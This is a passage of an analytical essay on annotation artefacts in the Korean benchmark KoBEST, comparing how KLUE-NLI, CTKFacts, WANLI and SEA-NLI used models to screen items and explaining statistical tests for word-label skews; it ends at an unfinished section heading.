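Kim and colleagues report serious artefacts, especially in KB-WiC and KB-COPA. More than 70% of the questions with number-related expressions had the label False. Items with certain phrases, such as "hot/cold" and "did/did not", were also highly skewed towards False. The paper does not give the number of items with these expressions or the overall share of False labels, so the strength of the cues is hard to judge.

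It is also unclear which tasks these figures describe. A KB-COPA label marks whether the first or second alternative is correct, as SK Telecom's *Dataset Card for KoBEST* confirms. Only KB-BoolQ and KB-WiC use True and False labels.

The finding about numbers could describe either KB-BoolQ or KB-WiC. It fits KB-BoolQ best, because that is the only task with written yes/no questions. An annotator who needs a question with the answer "no" can change a date or an amount from the paragraph, which is about as easy as adding "not" to a photo caption. But the paper lists KB-WiC, not KB-BoolQ, among the worst affected tasks. KB-WiC's rules allowed numerals as target words, and some Korean numerals are homonyms. For example, *il* can mean "one", "work" or "day", which makes it a convenient target for a False item.

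"Hot/cold" probably comes from KB-COPA, since the near-duplicates that the linguists found there include items about hot and cold weather. "False" may then mean a wrong alternative. If one alternative says "hot" and the other says "cold", exactly one of them is wrong, so the pair as a whole can't be skewed. The skew would have to come from one of the two words, or from items in which only one alternative mentions temperature. The same is true of "did/did not", where "did not" is the likely source of the skew.

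"False" could also be a slip for "the first alternative", because the released data code both as 0. The right answer would then have come first too often in these items, and the linguists could have fixed this by reordering the alternatives. If instead the wrong alternatives contained "did not" too often, the linguists would have had to rewrite sentences. A team that wants to copy the procedure therefore can't tell from these examples what the repair involved.

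The problems in KB-WiC are surprising if its sentences really came from dictionaries, because then nobody wrote them to fit a label. In that case, any cue must have entered when the annotators chose the target words and paired the sentences. Artefacts could then arise from these choices as well as from the writing habits that the audits of SNLI found, and using existing text would not prevent them.

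### Whether the review worked

The paper states that the linguists "successfully removed and modified" all such artefacts. This is plausible for the cues the team had found, since anyone who knows that "did not" is skewed can keep rewriting until it isn't. But the preprint gives no evidence for it. It doesn't name any ad-hoc model, count the revised items, report how skewed the cues were after the revision, or include partial-input scores. Without such scores, the claim can't cover cues the team failed to notice, and SNLI's many small cues suggest there could be many of these.

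It would have been far more informative to train the same partial-input model on the first draft and on the final version of each task and report both scores. If the score of a model that saw only the KB-COPA alternatives had fallen from, say, 65% to 51%, this would be good evidence that the review removed most of what such a model can exploit. A fall from 65% to 63% would mean that the linguists had removed the conspicuous phrases but left most of the problem. The statement in the paper is compatible with both outcomes.

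Outsiders cannot make this comparison without the drafts, but they can test the final version because SK Telecom has released the data. They could check whether a model still beats chance when the premise is hidden in KB-COPA, the context in KB-HellaSwag, or the paragraph in KB-BoolQ, or when it is given only the target word in KB-WiC. No other team appears to have published such a check.

It is unclear exactly which items the paper describes, because SK Telecom's released dataset, *kobest_v1*, has fewer items for two tasks. Its data viewer shows about 4,580 items for KB-COPA and 5,190 for KB-WiC, while the paper reports 5,076 and 5,838. The other tasks match, apart from an extra file for KB-SentiNeg. The review found the worst artefacts in KB-COPA and KB-WiC, so a later clean-up could conceivably explain the difference, but SK Telecom gives no reason for it. The dataset card's sections on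 the annotation process, biases and known limitations contain only a note that more information is needed.

### Baseline scores and the gap to humans

Kim and colleagues trained four Korean language models on each task and also tested a much larger one, KoGPT3-39B, with at most ten examples in its prompt. The table shows some of the results as F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and combine the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct with the share of items with that label that the model finds.

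| | KB-BoolQ | KB-COPA | KB-WiC | KB-HellaSwag | KB-SentiNeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoELECTRA, trained | 75.1 | 81.5 | 79.7 | 74.7 | 91.9 |
| KoGPT3-1.2B, trained | 73.5 | 79.3 | 68.4 | 73.8 | 89.5 |
| KoGPT3-39B, ten examples | 46.9 | 80.9 | 52.2 | 58.7 | 91.6 |
| Humans | 95.1 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 92.4 | 99.0 |

KoELECTRA was the best model, with an average of 80.6, compared with 96.2 for humans. The human scores, which come from ten volunteers and a random sample of 100 items per task, are good evidence that most labels are right and most items are clear. Humans scored lowest on KB-HellaSwag, where the linguists had found contexts with too little detail, so a few such items may have survived the review.

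The gap of almost 16 points shows that the models of 2022 had room to improve, but it is very weak evidence about cues. A cue that helps with some items can raise a model's score a lot and still leave it well below the human score. For example, two models could both get 80% of the items in a two-choice test right. One can solve 60% of the items and guesses on the rest, which adds 20 points. The other can solve only 20%, but cues lead it to the right answer on three quarters of the remaining items, which adds 60 points. Both are equally far from the human score. SNLI has strong cues, yet even the best model that Gururangan and colleagues tested made many mistakes.

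The difference between trained and prompted models is a little more informative. KoGPT3-39B was given only ten examples of each task, so it had hardly any opportunity to learn cues peculiar to KoBEST. Yet it almost equalled KoELECTRA on KB-COPA, which suggests that a model doesn't need such cues to reach about 81 there. On KB-WiC, however, it scored 52.2, while KoGPT3-1.2B, about a thirtieth of its size, reached 68.4 after training on 3,318 items. The smaller model must have learned something useful from those items, perhaps only what the task is, since large models can fail when a prompt doesn't make the task clear. But it may also have learned cues, so KB-WiC and KB-BoolQ, which shows a similar difference, would be good places to start an audit.

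With no examples, KoGPT3-39B scored 33.1 on KB-BoolQ and 34.7 on KB-WiC, probably because it gave the same answer almost every time. If the two labels are equally common and a model always gives the same one, its F1 is about 67 for that label and 0 for the other, which averages to about 33.

### A negation test with a built-in check

For KB-SentiNeg, the team used a different method that makes reliance on cues easier to measure. Annotators wrote new product reviews, modelled on real ones from shopping websites, and labelled them as positive or negative. The team then took 397 reviews from the training set and had annotators reverse their meaning. For instance, the positive review "The lid opens well!" became the negative review "The lid does not open well!" Annotators could add or remove a negation, replace a word with its opposite, or do both. They could also swap an idiom for one with the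 opposite meaning. The reversed reviews became the test set, while the originals stayed in the training set.

The development set contains ordinary reviews, so the drop in score between it and the test set shows how much the reversal hurts a model's performance. KoELECTRA's score fell 7.5 points, from 99.4 to 91.9, while KoBART's fell 10.1 points and KoBERT's fell 12.3. Kim and colleagues conclude that language models are vulnerable to simple negation, and they compare their results with English studies that they say found models incapable of understanding negation.

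The drop supports the first of these statements much better than the second. A model unaffected by the change would give each test review the label it had learned for the original and be wrong almost every time. KoBERT still scored 86.8, so even the weakest of the four models responded to most of the changes.

That doesn't mean that the models understood them. "Not" is probably more common in complaints than in praise, and a model that had learned this cue would get the review of the lid right. Items in which a negation turns a complaint into praise, such as a review saying that a bottle does not leak, are more revealing. The paper reports one score for all methods of reversal together, so it doesn't show how the models did on such items. However, SK Telecom has released the 397 originals in a separate file, so anyone could now sort the pairs by type.

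What KB-SentiNeg measures also depends on whether the model was trained on the original reviews. A model that was trained on them may misjudge the reversed versions because of what it learned from the originals. A model that is only prompted with the test reviews has not seen the originals, unless KoBEST was in its training data, so for that model KB-SentiNeg is just a short sentiment test with a lot of negation. Most researchers now use KoBEST by prompting.

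### How researchers use KoBEST now

KoBEST became a standard test for Korean language models soon after its release. *A Technical Report for Polyglot-Ko* (2023) used four KoBEST tasks to compare a new family of open Korean models with others. It reported an F1 of 0.79 on KB-COPA for the largest new model, which was given no examples.

The best models of that year were already close to the human scores on some tasks. *HAE-RAE Bench* (2023), which introduced another Korean benchmark, reports that GPT-4 scored about 97 on KB-BoolQ and 99 on KB-SentiNeg. On the same KB-COPA items, GPT-4 scored 95.7 with English instructions and 52.4 with Korean ones. The exception was KB-HellaSwag, where GPT-4's scores of 73.0 and 76.6 were similar to KoELECTRA's.

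Such high scores make a benchmark less useful for comparing strong models. *KAIO* (2025), a collection of harder Korean questions, argues that once scores exceed 80%, a difference such as 85% against 90% is likely to reflect artefacts or annotation noise more than ability. The argument is about Korean benchmarks in general, not measured cues in KoBEST, but it makes KoBEST's missing partial-input scores more important. Without them, nobody knows how large a difference the remaining artefacts could produce.

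In 2025 and 2026, KoBEST served mainly to test smaller models and new training methods. *KORMo* (2025), which presents an open Korean model, included it among the tests for models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. *ELO* (2026) used it to measure the Korean ability of multilingual models after further training. *SCRIPT* (2026), which proposes a way to give models information about the parts of Korean characters, is closer to KoBEST's original design because it trained its models on all five tasks before testing them.

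Researchers now interpret some small differences in scores. In *TELLME* (2026), a training method raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2 from 0.508 to 0.568 without examples and from 0.543 to 0.598 with five examples. A model's general tendency to choose one answer or one kind of wording could plausibly shift scores by that much.

*Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not* (2026), a study of a new model architecture, reports that the model scored best on KB-COPA and KB-SentiNeg and closer to chance on KB-WiC and KB-BoolQ. It takes this as a sign that the model had acquired useful causal and sentiment-related reasoning in Korean. KoGPT3-39B had shown the same pattern four years earlier, so the tasks themselves may partly explain it.

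One such explanation is the way researchers score prompted models. For KB-COPA and KB-HellaSwag, Kim and colleagues joined each candidate to the premise or context and chose the one that made the whole text most predictable for the model. This method can favour a candidate because it is a more ordinary sentence, whether or not it follows from what came before. KB-WiC and KB-BoolQ have no such candidates, and the model answers a question with yes or no. Researchers could measure how much the candidates' wording contributes by scoring them without the premise, which would be equivalent to using a partial-input model and would require no training.

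Newer Korean benchmark suites include little of KoBEST. KB-HellaSwag is the only KoBEST task in Seoul National University's collection of Korean benchmarks. The collection lists 3,665 training, 700 development and 1,404 test items for the task, but these are the sizes of KB-BoolQ. SK Telecom's dataset card contains the same mistake. *Constructing Korean Benchmark Suite for Reliable Evaluation of Foundation Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, does not include KoBEST. For its own multiple-choice tasks, it reports an additional score meant to show whether models use the question or merely prefer certain choices.

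## How other benchmark teams put a model in the construction loop

KoBEST's linguists looked at a model's predictions and then rewrote items. Other benchmark teams have used a model during construction to choose test items, find wrong labels or decide which items to replace. Four of their reports describe the process in more detail than the KoBEST paper does, and some also measure the cues that remained.

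### KLUE-NLI: selecting the test items

*KLUE* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2021) is an earlier collection of eight Korean tasks, including an NLI dataset built much like SNLI. The team took about 10,000 premises from news, Wikipedia and online reviews, and had 11 workers write one hypothesis per label for each premise. Because the team knew about SNLI's artefacts, it told the writers to keep hypotheses similar in length across labels, to avoid repeating particular words, and to vary how they made a sentence true or false. Four other workers then labelled each pair.

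To deal with the cues that remained, the team trained a RoBERTa model on the hypotheses alone. For each hypothesis, the model gives a probability for each of the three labels. If the hypothesis contains no clue, each probability should be one third. The team measured the distance from this ideal with cross-entropy:

distance = −(1/3) × [log p(entailment) + log p(neutral) + log p(contradiction)]

Park and colleagues name the measure but don't give its formula. They must have used this form, because swapping the prediction and the ideal would give every hypothesis the same value. With natural logarithms, the smallest distance is log 3, or 1.10, when all three probabilities are equal. The distance is 1.11 for probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, 1.61 for 80%, 10% and 10%, and 3.08 for 98%, 1% and 1%.

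The team averaged the distance over the three hypotheses for each premise to keep each group of three together. It then randomly split the 20% of groups with the lowest averages into a development set and a test set of 3,000 pairs each. The other 24,998 pairs became the training set.

This avoids the main weakness of a random split. A model can still learn cues from KLUE-NLI's training set, but they should help it much less on the test set. However, because the distances are averaged, a hypothesis with an obvious cue can enter the test set if its two companions have none. For example, a set with distances of 1.11, 1.11 and 1.61 has a lower average than one with three distances of 1.30.

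The distance also doesn't depend on the correct label, so a confident prediction counts against an item whether the prediction is right or wrong. The method therefore tends to exclude items in which a cue points to the wrong answer. Those items best expose a model that relies on cues, and Gururangan and colleagues put them in their Hard sets. On KLUE-NLI's test, cues give such a model little help but seldom lead it to a wrong answer.

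Selecting items that are hard for a model could also fill a test with vague or mislabelled ones. Park and colleagues checked this by having four students of Korean linguistics label 100 test pairs. At least three of the four agreed with the official label on 95 pairs, so the selection does not seem to have added many bad items.

Park and colleagues describe their method as an extension of PMI, the measure that Gururangan and colleagues used to rank words. They correctly rewrite PMI as log [p(label given word) / p(label)], but then state that it is proportional to p(label given word). PMI rises with that probability, but not in proportion to it. With three equally common labels, doubling the probability from 0.4 to 0.8 raises PMI almost fivefold, from 0.18 to 0.88. The error doesn't affect the selection, which never uses PMI, and it wouldn't change a ranking of words for a single label.

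If the three labels are equally common and the model's probabilities are taken as p(label given hypothesis), the distance equals log 3 minus the average PMI between the hypothesis and each label.

### CTKFacts: correcting labels

CTKFacts is a Czech dataset for automated fact-checking. Each item pairs a claim with evidence from a news agency's archive, and the label is "supports", "refutes" or "not enough info". Ullrich, Drchal and colleagues (2022) had 163 journalism students write true claims based on news paragraphs, alter them (for example, by negating or rephrasing them), and label the results.

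The students often disagreed, so the researchers first went through every pair of conflicting labels and removed 835 faulty annotations. They then set aside about a tenth of the claims, trained several models on the rest, and showed an expert the set-aside claims that the best model had got wrong. The expert also saw the model's answer, and could delete the students' annotation or propose a new one. The corrections went into the database before the next pass, and the process continued until every claim had been set aside once. The expert disagreed with another 846 annotations and proposed 463 corrections.

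The rotation gives every item a prediction from a model that has not trained on it, which solves a problem that the KoBEST paper leaves open. But the CTKFacts team looked at the model's errors, which is mainly a way to find wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have the wrong label, and a model finds the true answer to 80% of all items. It will appear to be wrong on 190 of the 950 correctly labelled items and about 45 of the 50 mislabelled ones. The second share is higher because the model can match a wrong label only by making the same mistake as the annotator. Wrong labels then make up 19% of the apparent errors but less than 1% of the apparent successes.

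Cues have the opposite effect. If 80 of the 100 hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions, a model that follows the cue gets those 80 right, and someone who reviews only its errors will see the 20 exceptions. To find the cue, a reviewer has to look for what the successes have in common. Errors can help if the reviewer groups them by the model's answer, since all 20 would be sentences with "nobody" wrongly labelled "contradiction". An expert who judges one item at a time, as in CTKFacts, is unlikely to notice the pattern.

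The most common labelling error in CTKFacts shows how different the two faults are. Students would mark the claim that Prague had opened a new museum as refuted when the evidence was that it had opened a new cinema. An expert can see from this one item that the right label is "not enough info". Over both rounds of cleaning, refuted claims fell from 849 to 720 and claims with not enough information rose from 803 to 955, as expected if this error was common.

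The method can miss wrong labels that match a cue. If a student wrongly marks a claim containing "is not" as refuted, a model that associates those words with refutation will predict the same label, and the expert will never see the claim.

Ullrich and colleagues looked for cues separately, by counting words. After they balanced the labels, 79% of the claims with *není* ("is not") were refuted, as were 78% of those with "doesn't have" and 70% of those with "won't". Each of these words occurs in about 1% of claims or fewer, so none can raise a model's score much by itself. But many small cues could add up, as in SNLI, and testing a partial-input model would have shown whether they do.

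### WANLI: a language model writes and people judge

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the items in *WANLI*. They started by training a RoBERTa model on both sentences of each MultiNLI item. After each pass through the training data, they recorded the probability the model gave the correct label, and they selected the quarter of items for which this probability varied most. Items that a cue gives away should be rare in this group, since a model tends to learn them early and then keep getting them right.

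For each selected item, the team found four similar ones with the same label and gave GPT-3 all five as examples to imitate. One selected item, for example, equates a 5% chance that a part is free of defects with a 95% chance that it has one, and GPT-3 produced a similar pair in which 1% of the seats are vacant and 99% are occupied. The team discarded obvious failures, such as pairs of identical sentences, and kept the half of the remaining pairs for which RoBERTa's predictions had varied most during training.

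Two workers then reviewed each of 118,724 pairs. They chose a label and could revise the text or reject the pair. The final dataset has 107,885 items, and 3.54% of them contain a revision.

That share is low partly because the team restricted revision. In pilots, workers given a lot of freedom often reintroduced artefacts known from earlier datasets. Even when the instructions asked for minimal changes, many revisions made the item much simpler. Liu and colleagues therefore accepted a revision only if both workers had revised the item. They give no figures for the problem, but model-driven review runs the same risk because it depends on people rewriting text. Unlike WANLI's workers, KoBEST's linguists knew which phrases to avoid and could check their changes in a further round.

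The hypothesis alone is a weaker cue to the label in WANLI than in MultiNLI. With equal amounts of data and balanced labels, a fastText classifier trained only on hypotheses scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MultiNLI, so its margin over chance was about half as large on WANLI. Similarity in meaning between the premise and hypothesis is also a weaker cue. In MultiNLI, neutral hypotheses are typically closer in meaning to the premise than contradictions are, but in WANLI the two labels are almost indistinguishable by this measure.

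However, WANLI has cues that MultiNLI lacks. A classifier given only the premise scored 42.9% on WANLI, which can't happen in MultiNLI because every premise there appears with all three labels. Some words, including "second" and "was", are also linked to a label for no obvious reason. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have reproduced patterns from the prompts, which had different wording and examples for each label. A reviewer who looked only for the known habits of human writers would miss these cues.

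A RoBERTa model trained on WANLI did better on eight other NLI tests than one trained on MultiNLI, although WANLI is about a quarter of the size. On HANS, which includes items where word overlap between the two sentences suggests the wrong answer, the WANLI-trained model's accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 78.1% for the MultiNLI-trained model. The WANLI-trained model therefore probably relied less on word overlap. But the two datasets differ in who wrote the items and how they were selected and labelled, and Liu and colleagues could not afford to test these differences separately.

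### Why generated items need screening

Language models can leave much stronger cues than people do when nobody selects and reviews their output. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. BERT models trained on the resulting hypotheses alone scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on human-written hypotheses for the same premises.

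The models often reused the same formulas. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by having the people swim, and "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in its 133,629 training pairs. The prompt also introduced cues. In Llama's data, 95% of the hypotheses with the word "catch" were neutral, and "catch" appeared in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis. This makes it more plausible that the examples in SNLI's instructions primed its human writers.

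### SEA-NLI: regenerating items that models get right

SEA-NLI tests knowledge about eight Southeast Asian countries, and its construction resembles KoBEST's review more closely than that of the other three datasets. In one item, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the hypothesis is that he bought a bedding item. The hypothesis is a contradiction because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

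*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) began with a pilot of 2,400 pairs written by GPT-5.2. The team found that some frequent words were tied to particular labels and banned those words in the final prompt. The prompt also limited differences in length, prohibited contradictions made just by adding "not", and excluded words like "might" from neutral hypotheses. GPT-5.2 then wrote three hypotheses for each of 7,904 topics, which gave 23,712 pairs.

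Two models screened these pairs. One was a bag-of-words model, a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order. The other was DeBERTa-v3, a stronger language model already trained for NLI. If either labelled a pair correctly, GPT-5.2 rewrote it under stricter instructions. This is a form of adversarial filtering, which automatically removes or replaces items that are easy for a trained model. Only 492 pairs (2.07%) passed in the first round. The next three rounds added 1.23%, 1.28% and 0.82%, and the team stopped because the yield was so low.

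SEA-NLI's rounds resemble KoBEST's, but nobody had to work out why an item was easy. Once KoBEST's linguists identified a phrase that revealed the answer, they could correct it throughout the dataset. In SEA-NLI, people identified such cues only in the pilot. After that, GPT-5.2 replaced items one by one without being told which words had revealed the answer.

The pass rate is low, given that about 44% of the pairs would have passed if the two filters' predictions had been independent random guesses. One possible reason is that the bag-of-words classifier may have been trained on the same pairs it was predicting, as Chomphooyod and colleagues do not mention using separate training data. It could then have got many of them right by memorising accidental combinations of words.

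The size of the final dataset is also puzzling. Its "hard" part contains 717 pairs from the later rounds. Its "normal" part is supposed to contain the items that passed the first round, but only 492 pairs passed and this part has 1,443, three for each of 481 premises. The paper does not explain the difference. Perhaps the team kept all three hypotheses whenever one of them passed, in which case at least one filter would have solved about two thirds of the normal part.

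Finally, 27 native speakers reviewed the data, changing 8.89% of the labels and flagging 1.48% of the items for other problems. So many label changes are not surprising, because the filters keep items on which two models disagree with the label, and CTKFacts showed that wrong labels are concentrated among such items. An item can pass because its label is wrong and DeBERTa's answer is right. Once a reviewer corrects the label, DeBERTa solves the item, and the team does not report running the filters again. The number of reviewers also varied by country, with eight for the Thai items but only one for the 331 Filipino items.

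### Cues that remained in SEA-NLI

An appendix to the SEA-NLI paper reports the same measurements before and after the review, which the KoBEST paper does not. Chomphooyod and colleagues tried two rules that need no understanding of the text. The first predicts entailment when the hypothesis shares the most words with the premise, contradiction for a medium overlap and neutral for the least. The second does the same with the length of the hypothesis, from longest to shortest. The table shows the F1 scores of the two rules on the English text.

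| Rule | Before filtering | Normal part | Hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 56.95 | 54.09 | 39.66 |
| Hypothesis length | 51.02 | 39.02 | 54.04 |

Each part lost most of one cue and kept the other. The overlap rule barely got worse on the normal part, and the length rule did slightly better on the hard part than before filtering. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute this last result to the hard part's uneven label distribution, in which entailment is the most common label. That may contribute, but the overlap rule scored much lower on the same items with the same labels. These figures are hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere in the paper that they found no patterns a model could use as a shortcut.

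They also tested for cues in the hypotheses by giving two large language models only the hypothesis and asking for the label. The F1 scores were between 21 and 29, below the 33 expected from guessing, so they concluded that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. This test is much weaker than training a model on the hypotheses alone, because a model that is only prompted has no chance to learn the dataset's cues. Elazar and colleagues warn against a similar test, in which a model made for two inputs receives only one, because its answers may just reflect the unfamiliar format.

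A score below chance most likely means that the models gave one answer too often, as KoGPT3-39B probably did on two KoBEST tasks. Proebsting and Poliak found strong cues in generated text by training a classifier to look for them. The same check on SEA-NLI would be far more informative.

### What a correct answer from DeBERTa means

Chomphooyod and colleagues base the second filter on the argument that DeBERTa-v3 lacks knowledge of Southeast Asian culture, so any item it labels correctly must contain a shortcut. But DeBERTa sees both the premise and the hypothesis, so it may label an item correctly because the premise settles the answer. The inference would be reasonable if the model saw only the hypothesis.

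In one of the paper's examples, a customer in Thailand orders iced tea, and the vendor fills a plastic cup with ice and hands it over. The hypothesis is that the vendor served hot tea in a ceramic cup. A reader can see the contradiction without knowing anything about Thailand. Such an item is a poor test of cultural knowledge, but it doesn't necessarily have an annotation artefact. DeBERTa could also have learned some of the cultural facts from its training text, and even a model that guessed would be right a third of the time.

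An experiment by Srikanth and Rudinger suggests that the two filters provide very different evidence. On SNLI items whose labels they had changed by rewriting the premise, RoBERTa was right about 73% of the time, while a bag-of-words model, also given both sentences, was right on only 16%, presumably because the words of the unchanged hypothesis still favoured the old label. A correct answer from a bag-of-words model is therefore a fairly good sign of a cue, if the model has not trained on the item. A correct answer from a model like DeBERTa is a much weaker sign, but it still has some value, because RoBERTa sometimes still predicted the old label.

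The team could have made the filter more precise with Elazar and colleagues' test of attentiveness. If DeBERTa still answered "contradiction" after the premise was replaced with one from a different item, the hypothesis alone probably led to that answer, and GPT-5.2 should rewrite the pair. The test doesn't work for pairs that DeBERTa already calls neutral, so these would need a hypothesis-only model.

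Flagging too many items is wasteful and also affects what the remaining scores mean. Chomphooyod and colleagues selected the items in the hard part because DeBERTa got them wrong, so similar models should do badly on them whatever the reason for DeBERTa's errors. Averaged over 17 models, F1 on the English text fell from 84 on the normal part to 71 on the hard part, which the team takes as a sign that the hard part has fewer shortcuts and requires more cultural knowledge. But the drop was much larger for XLM-RoBERTa, a model of the same general kind as DeBERTa that the team had trained on older NLI data. Its F1 fell from 71 to 45, while that of Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model of a different kind, fell only from 91 to 82.

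Another of their experiments also casts doubt on this interpretation. They gave Gemma 3 the name of the culture and a summary of the topic with each English item. F1 rose by 4.4 points on the normal part but only 1.6 on the hard part, which should have gained more if missing knowledge were its main difficulty. The summaries may have lacked the relevant facts, but ambiguous wording or remaining label errors could also make the hard items difficult.

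### Choosing between the methods

The right method depends partly on how much work the items take to write. SEA-NLI started with 23,712 items, regenerated most of them up to three times, and ended with 2,160, which is practical only if a machine does the writing. If four annotators had written KoBEST's roughly 24,000 items and the team had kept 2% of them, it would have had about 500 items for five tasks. Selection, as in KLUE-NLI, discards no items, but it leaves the cues in the training data, and only a fifth of the items qualify as test material. Correcting labels removed only 19 of CTKFacts's 3,116 claims, but it doesn't remove cues.

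Rewriting by hand can remove a known cue from both the training and test data, but the team then needs to check for new ones. It could combine methods from the other projects by training a partial-input model, as Park and colleagues did, and rotating the data, as Ullrich and colleagues did. Reviewers could then examine the model's most confident correct predictions. A second measurement after the revision, which Kim and colleagues do not report, would show whether the cues had become weaker.

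| Benchmark | What the model sees | What it singles out | What happens next | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLUE-NLI | Hypothesis only | Sets of items with predictions closest to uniform | These sets become the development and test data | Write and label all items beforehand |
| CTKFacts | Claim and evidence | Held-out items it gets wrong | An expert checks the labels | Write the claims, label them and correct the labels |
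| WANLI | Premise and hypothesis | Items on which its predictions vary during training | GPT-3 imitates them, and the model screens the results | Label the new items and revise a few |
| SEA-NLI | Premise and hypothesis | Items it gets right | GPT-5.2 writes them again | Check the final items and correct labels |
| KoBEST | Not reported | Words and phrases tied to a label | Linguists remove or rewrite them | Write the items, find the cues and revise |

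## What a link between a word and a label proves

KoBEST's linguists had to decide which links between a phrase and a label justified rewriting items, and Kim and colleagues give no rule for this. Statistics can show whether a link is likely to be due to chance. It is harder to tell whether a real link is an artefact, because words are also linked to labels in text that nobody wrote for a test.

### Competency problems

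*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives the strictest answer. It assumes that no single word in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the label. If a task has two labels, each should apply to half of the items that contain "not", half of those that contain "amazing", and so on for every word. The paper calls a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

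The condition seems reasonable for NLI, where the word "cat" in a hypothesis shouldn't indicate the label. It is more surprising for sentiment, since real reviews with the word "amazing" are mostly positive. Gardner and colleagues accept this, but argue that the link only reflects how often reviewers use the word in each way. A competent reader also understands "amazing" in a negated or sarcastic sentence. A system built only to sort reviews should use the link, but a test of whether a model understands language has to control for it. The condition is therefore a standard for tests, and ordinary text often won't meet it.

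### Writers' habits as biased sampling

To show how a skew arises, Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who draws items from a pool that meets the condition. If an item contains a certain word and has the label the writer doesn't associate with that word, the writer rejects the item with probability r and draws again.

Suppose the pool has 100 False and 100 True items that contain a number, and the writer rejects a share r of the True ones. That leaves 100 False items and 100 × (1 − r) True ones, so the share of False items is

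share = 1 / (2 − r)

The share is 50% if r is 0 and 100% if r is 1. A share of 70% corresponds to an r of about 0.57, as if the writer had thrown away 57 of the 100 True items.

Gardner and colleagues don't claim that annotators work like this. An annotator who makes a question false by changing a date may never consider the possible true questions about dates. But the data look the same either way, so the model is still useful for judging remedies. Collecting more items from the same writers leaves the share at 70% and only makes the skew easier to detect. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ and cancel out, but not if the same instructions gave them all the same habit.

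### Testing a single word

Even without any bias, a word will rarely have exactly equal numbers of each label. Gardner and colleagues use a standard test to see whether a difference is larger than chance would explain:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

n is the number of items that contain the word, p is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carries no information about the label. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z is the number of such deviations between p and p₀.

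Suppose half of all items in a dataset are False, but 70% of the items containing a certain cue are False. If the cue occurs in 10 items, z is 0.2 / √(0.25/10), or about 1.3. If it occurs in 100 items, z is 0.2 / 0.05, or 4.0. A fair coin gives at least 7 heads in 10 throws about one time in six, but at least 70 heads in 100 throws only about once in 25,000 attempts. KoBEST's figure of more than 70% is therefore hard to interpret without the number of items.

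The result also depends on p₀. If 60% of all items were False, the same 70 out of 100 would give a z of only 2.0. Gardner and colleagues set p₀ to one divided by the number of labels, which suits SNLI because its labels are balanced. For a dataset with unbalanced labels, the label's actual share is a better p₀.

The formula assumes that items are independent, but benchmark items often aren't. One annotator may write dozens of questions to the same pattern, and near-duplicates like those in KB-COPA count as separate evidence. Gardner and colleagues, in their analysis of SNLI, also counted a word twice if it occurred twice in the same item. In such cases z overstates the evidence for a skew.

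### Testing thousands of words at once

A team that looks for cues tests every word in its data, and some will look skewed just by chance. SNLI has about 28,000 different words. With a 1% risk of a false alarm for each word, the team could expect about 280 false alarms even if the dataset had no bias.

Gardner and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. The accepted risk per test becomes 0.01 / 28,000, or about one in 2.8 million, which raises the required z from 2.3 to about 5.0. The cue with 70 False items out of 100 would no longer pass unless it occurred in about 154 items with the same skew. With two equally common labels, even a word that occurs only in False items has to occur at least 25 times.

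The correction is cautious, so a word that fails the test may still be a cue. A team can use a less strict threshold if it tests fewer things, such as numbers, negations and a few other suspected cues, but it has to choose them before looking at the data. If reviewers notice that "three" and "1950" both tend to appear with the label False and then group all numbers together, they have in effect chosen one group out of many possible ones, and should check it on items they haven't yet looked at.

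Many words in SNLI pass even the strict test. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023), Serrano, Dodge and Smith count 2,381 training items with "nobody" in either sentence, of which 2,368 are contradictions, so z is about 68 by the formula above. But the two words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which are only mildly skewed but very common. PMI, which measures only the skew, would rank them low.

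A high z is therefore strong evidence of a skew, but the skew may be small. If 52% of 40,000 items containing a word are labelled False, z is 8, yet a model that always answered False for them would be right only two percentage points more often than by guessing. Gardner and colleagues argue that such mild skews still influence models. They gave ALBERT, a language model trained on SNLI, one word at a time as its entire input. On average, its probability for the associated label was 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest. This only weakly supports their claim about mild skews, because words with extreme skews also have a high z. The input was also very unnatural, as they acknowledge.

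A reviewer deciding what to rewrite needs z to rule out chance, and the skew and number of items to judge how much a model could gain.

### Three repairs compared

Suppose the imaginary 100 items with a number, 70 of them False, belong to a dataset of 1,000 items, half of them False. Deleting, adding or editing items can balance the labels among the items with a number, but each change also affects how other words are linked to the labels.

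Suppose "year" occurs in 40 False and 40 True items, so it is not a cue, and 28 of those False items are among the 70 with a number. If the linguists ignore "year" when choosing which items to delete or edit, 40% of the items they choose will contain it on average. The table assumes that 40% of newly written items do too.

| Repair | Items in dataset | With a number (False / True) | With "year" (False / True) |
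|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 70 / 30 | 40 / 40 |
| Delete 40 False items | 960 | 30 / 30 | 24 / 40 |
| Add 40 True items | 1,040 | 70 / 70 | 40 / 56 |
| Edit 20 items from False to True | 1,000 | 50 / 50 | 32 / 48 |

All three repairs make "year" lean towards True, with a z of 2.0 after deletion, 1.6 after addition and 1.8 after editing. None of these would be significant after correction for testing thousands of words, but in a dataset ten times as large the same shares would give a z of 5 to 6. If "year" had leaned towards False at the start, the repairs would have reduced that lean too. They also leave only about 48% of the whole dataset False, so the team would have to compensate with items that contain no number.

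Editing requires the fewest changes, and in a yes/no question changing a single word can be enough. If the paragraph says that a team won five titles and the question asks whether it won three, changing "three" to "five" reverses the answer.

### New cues created by removal

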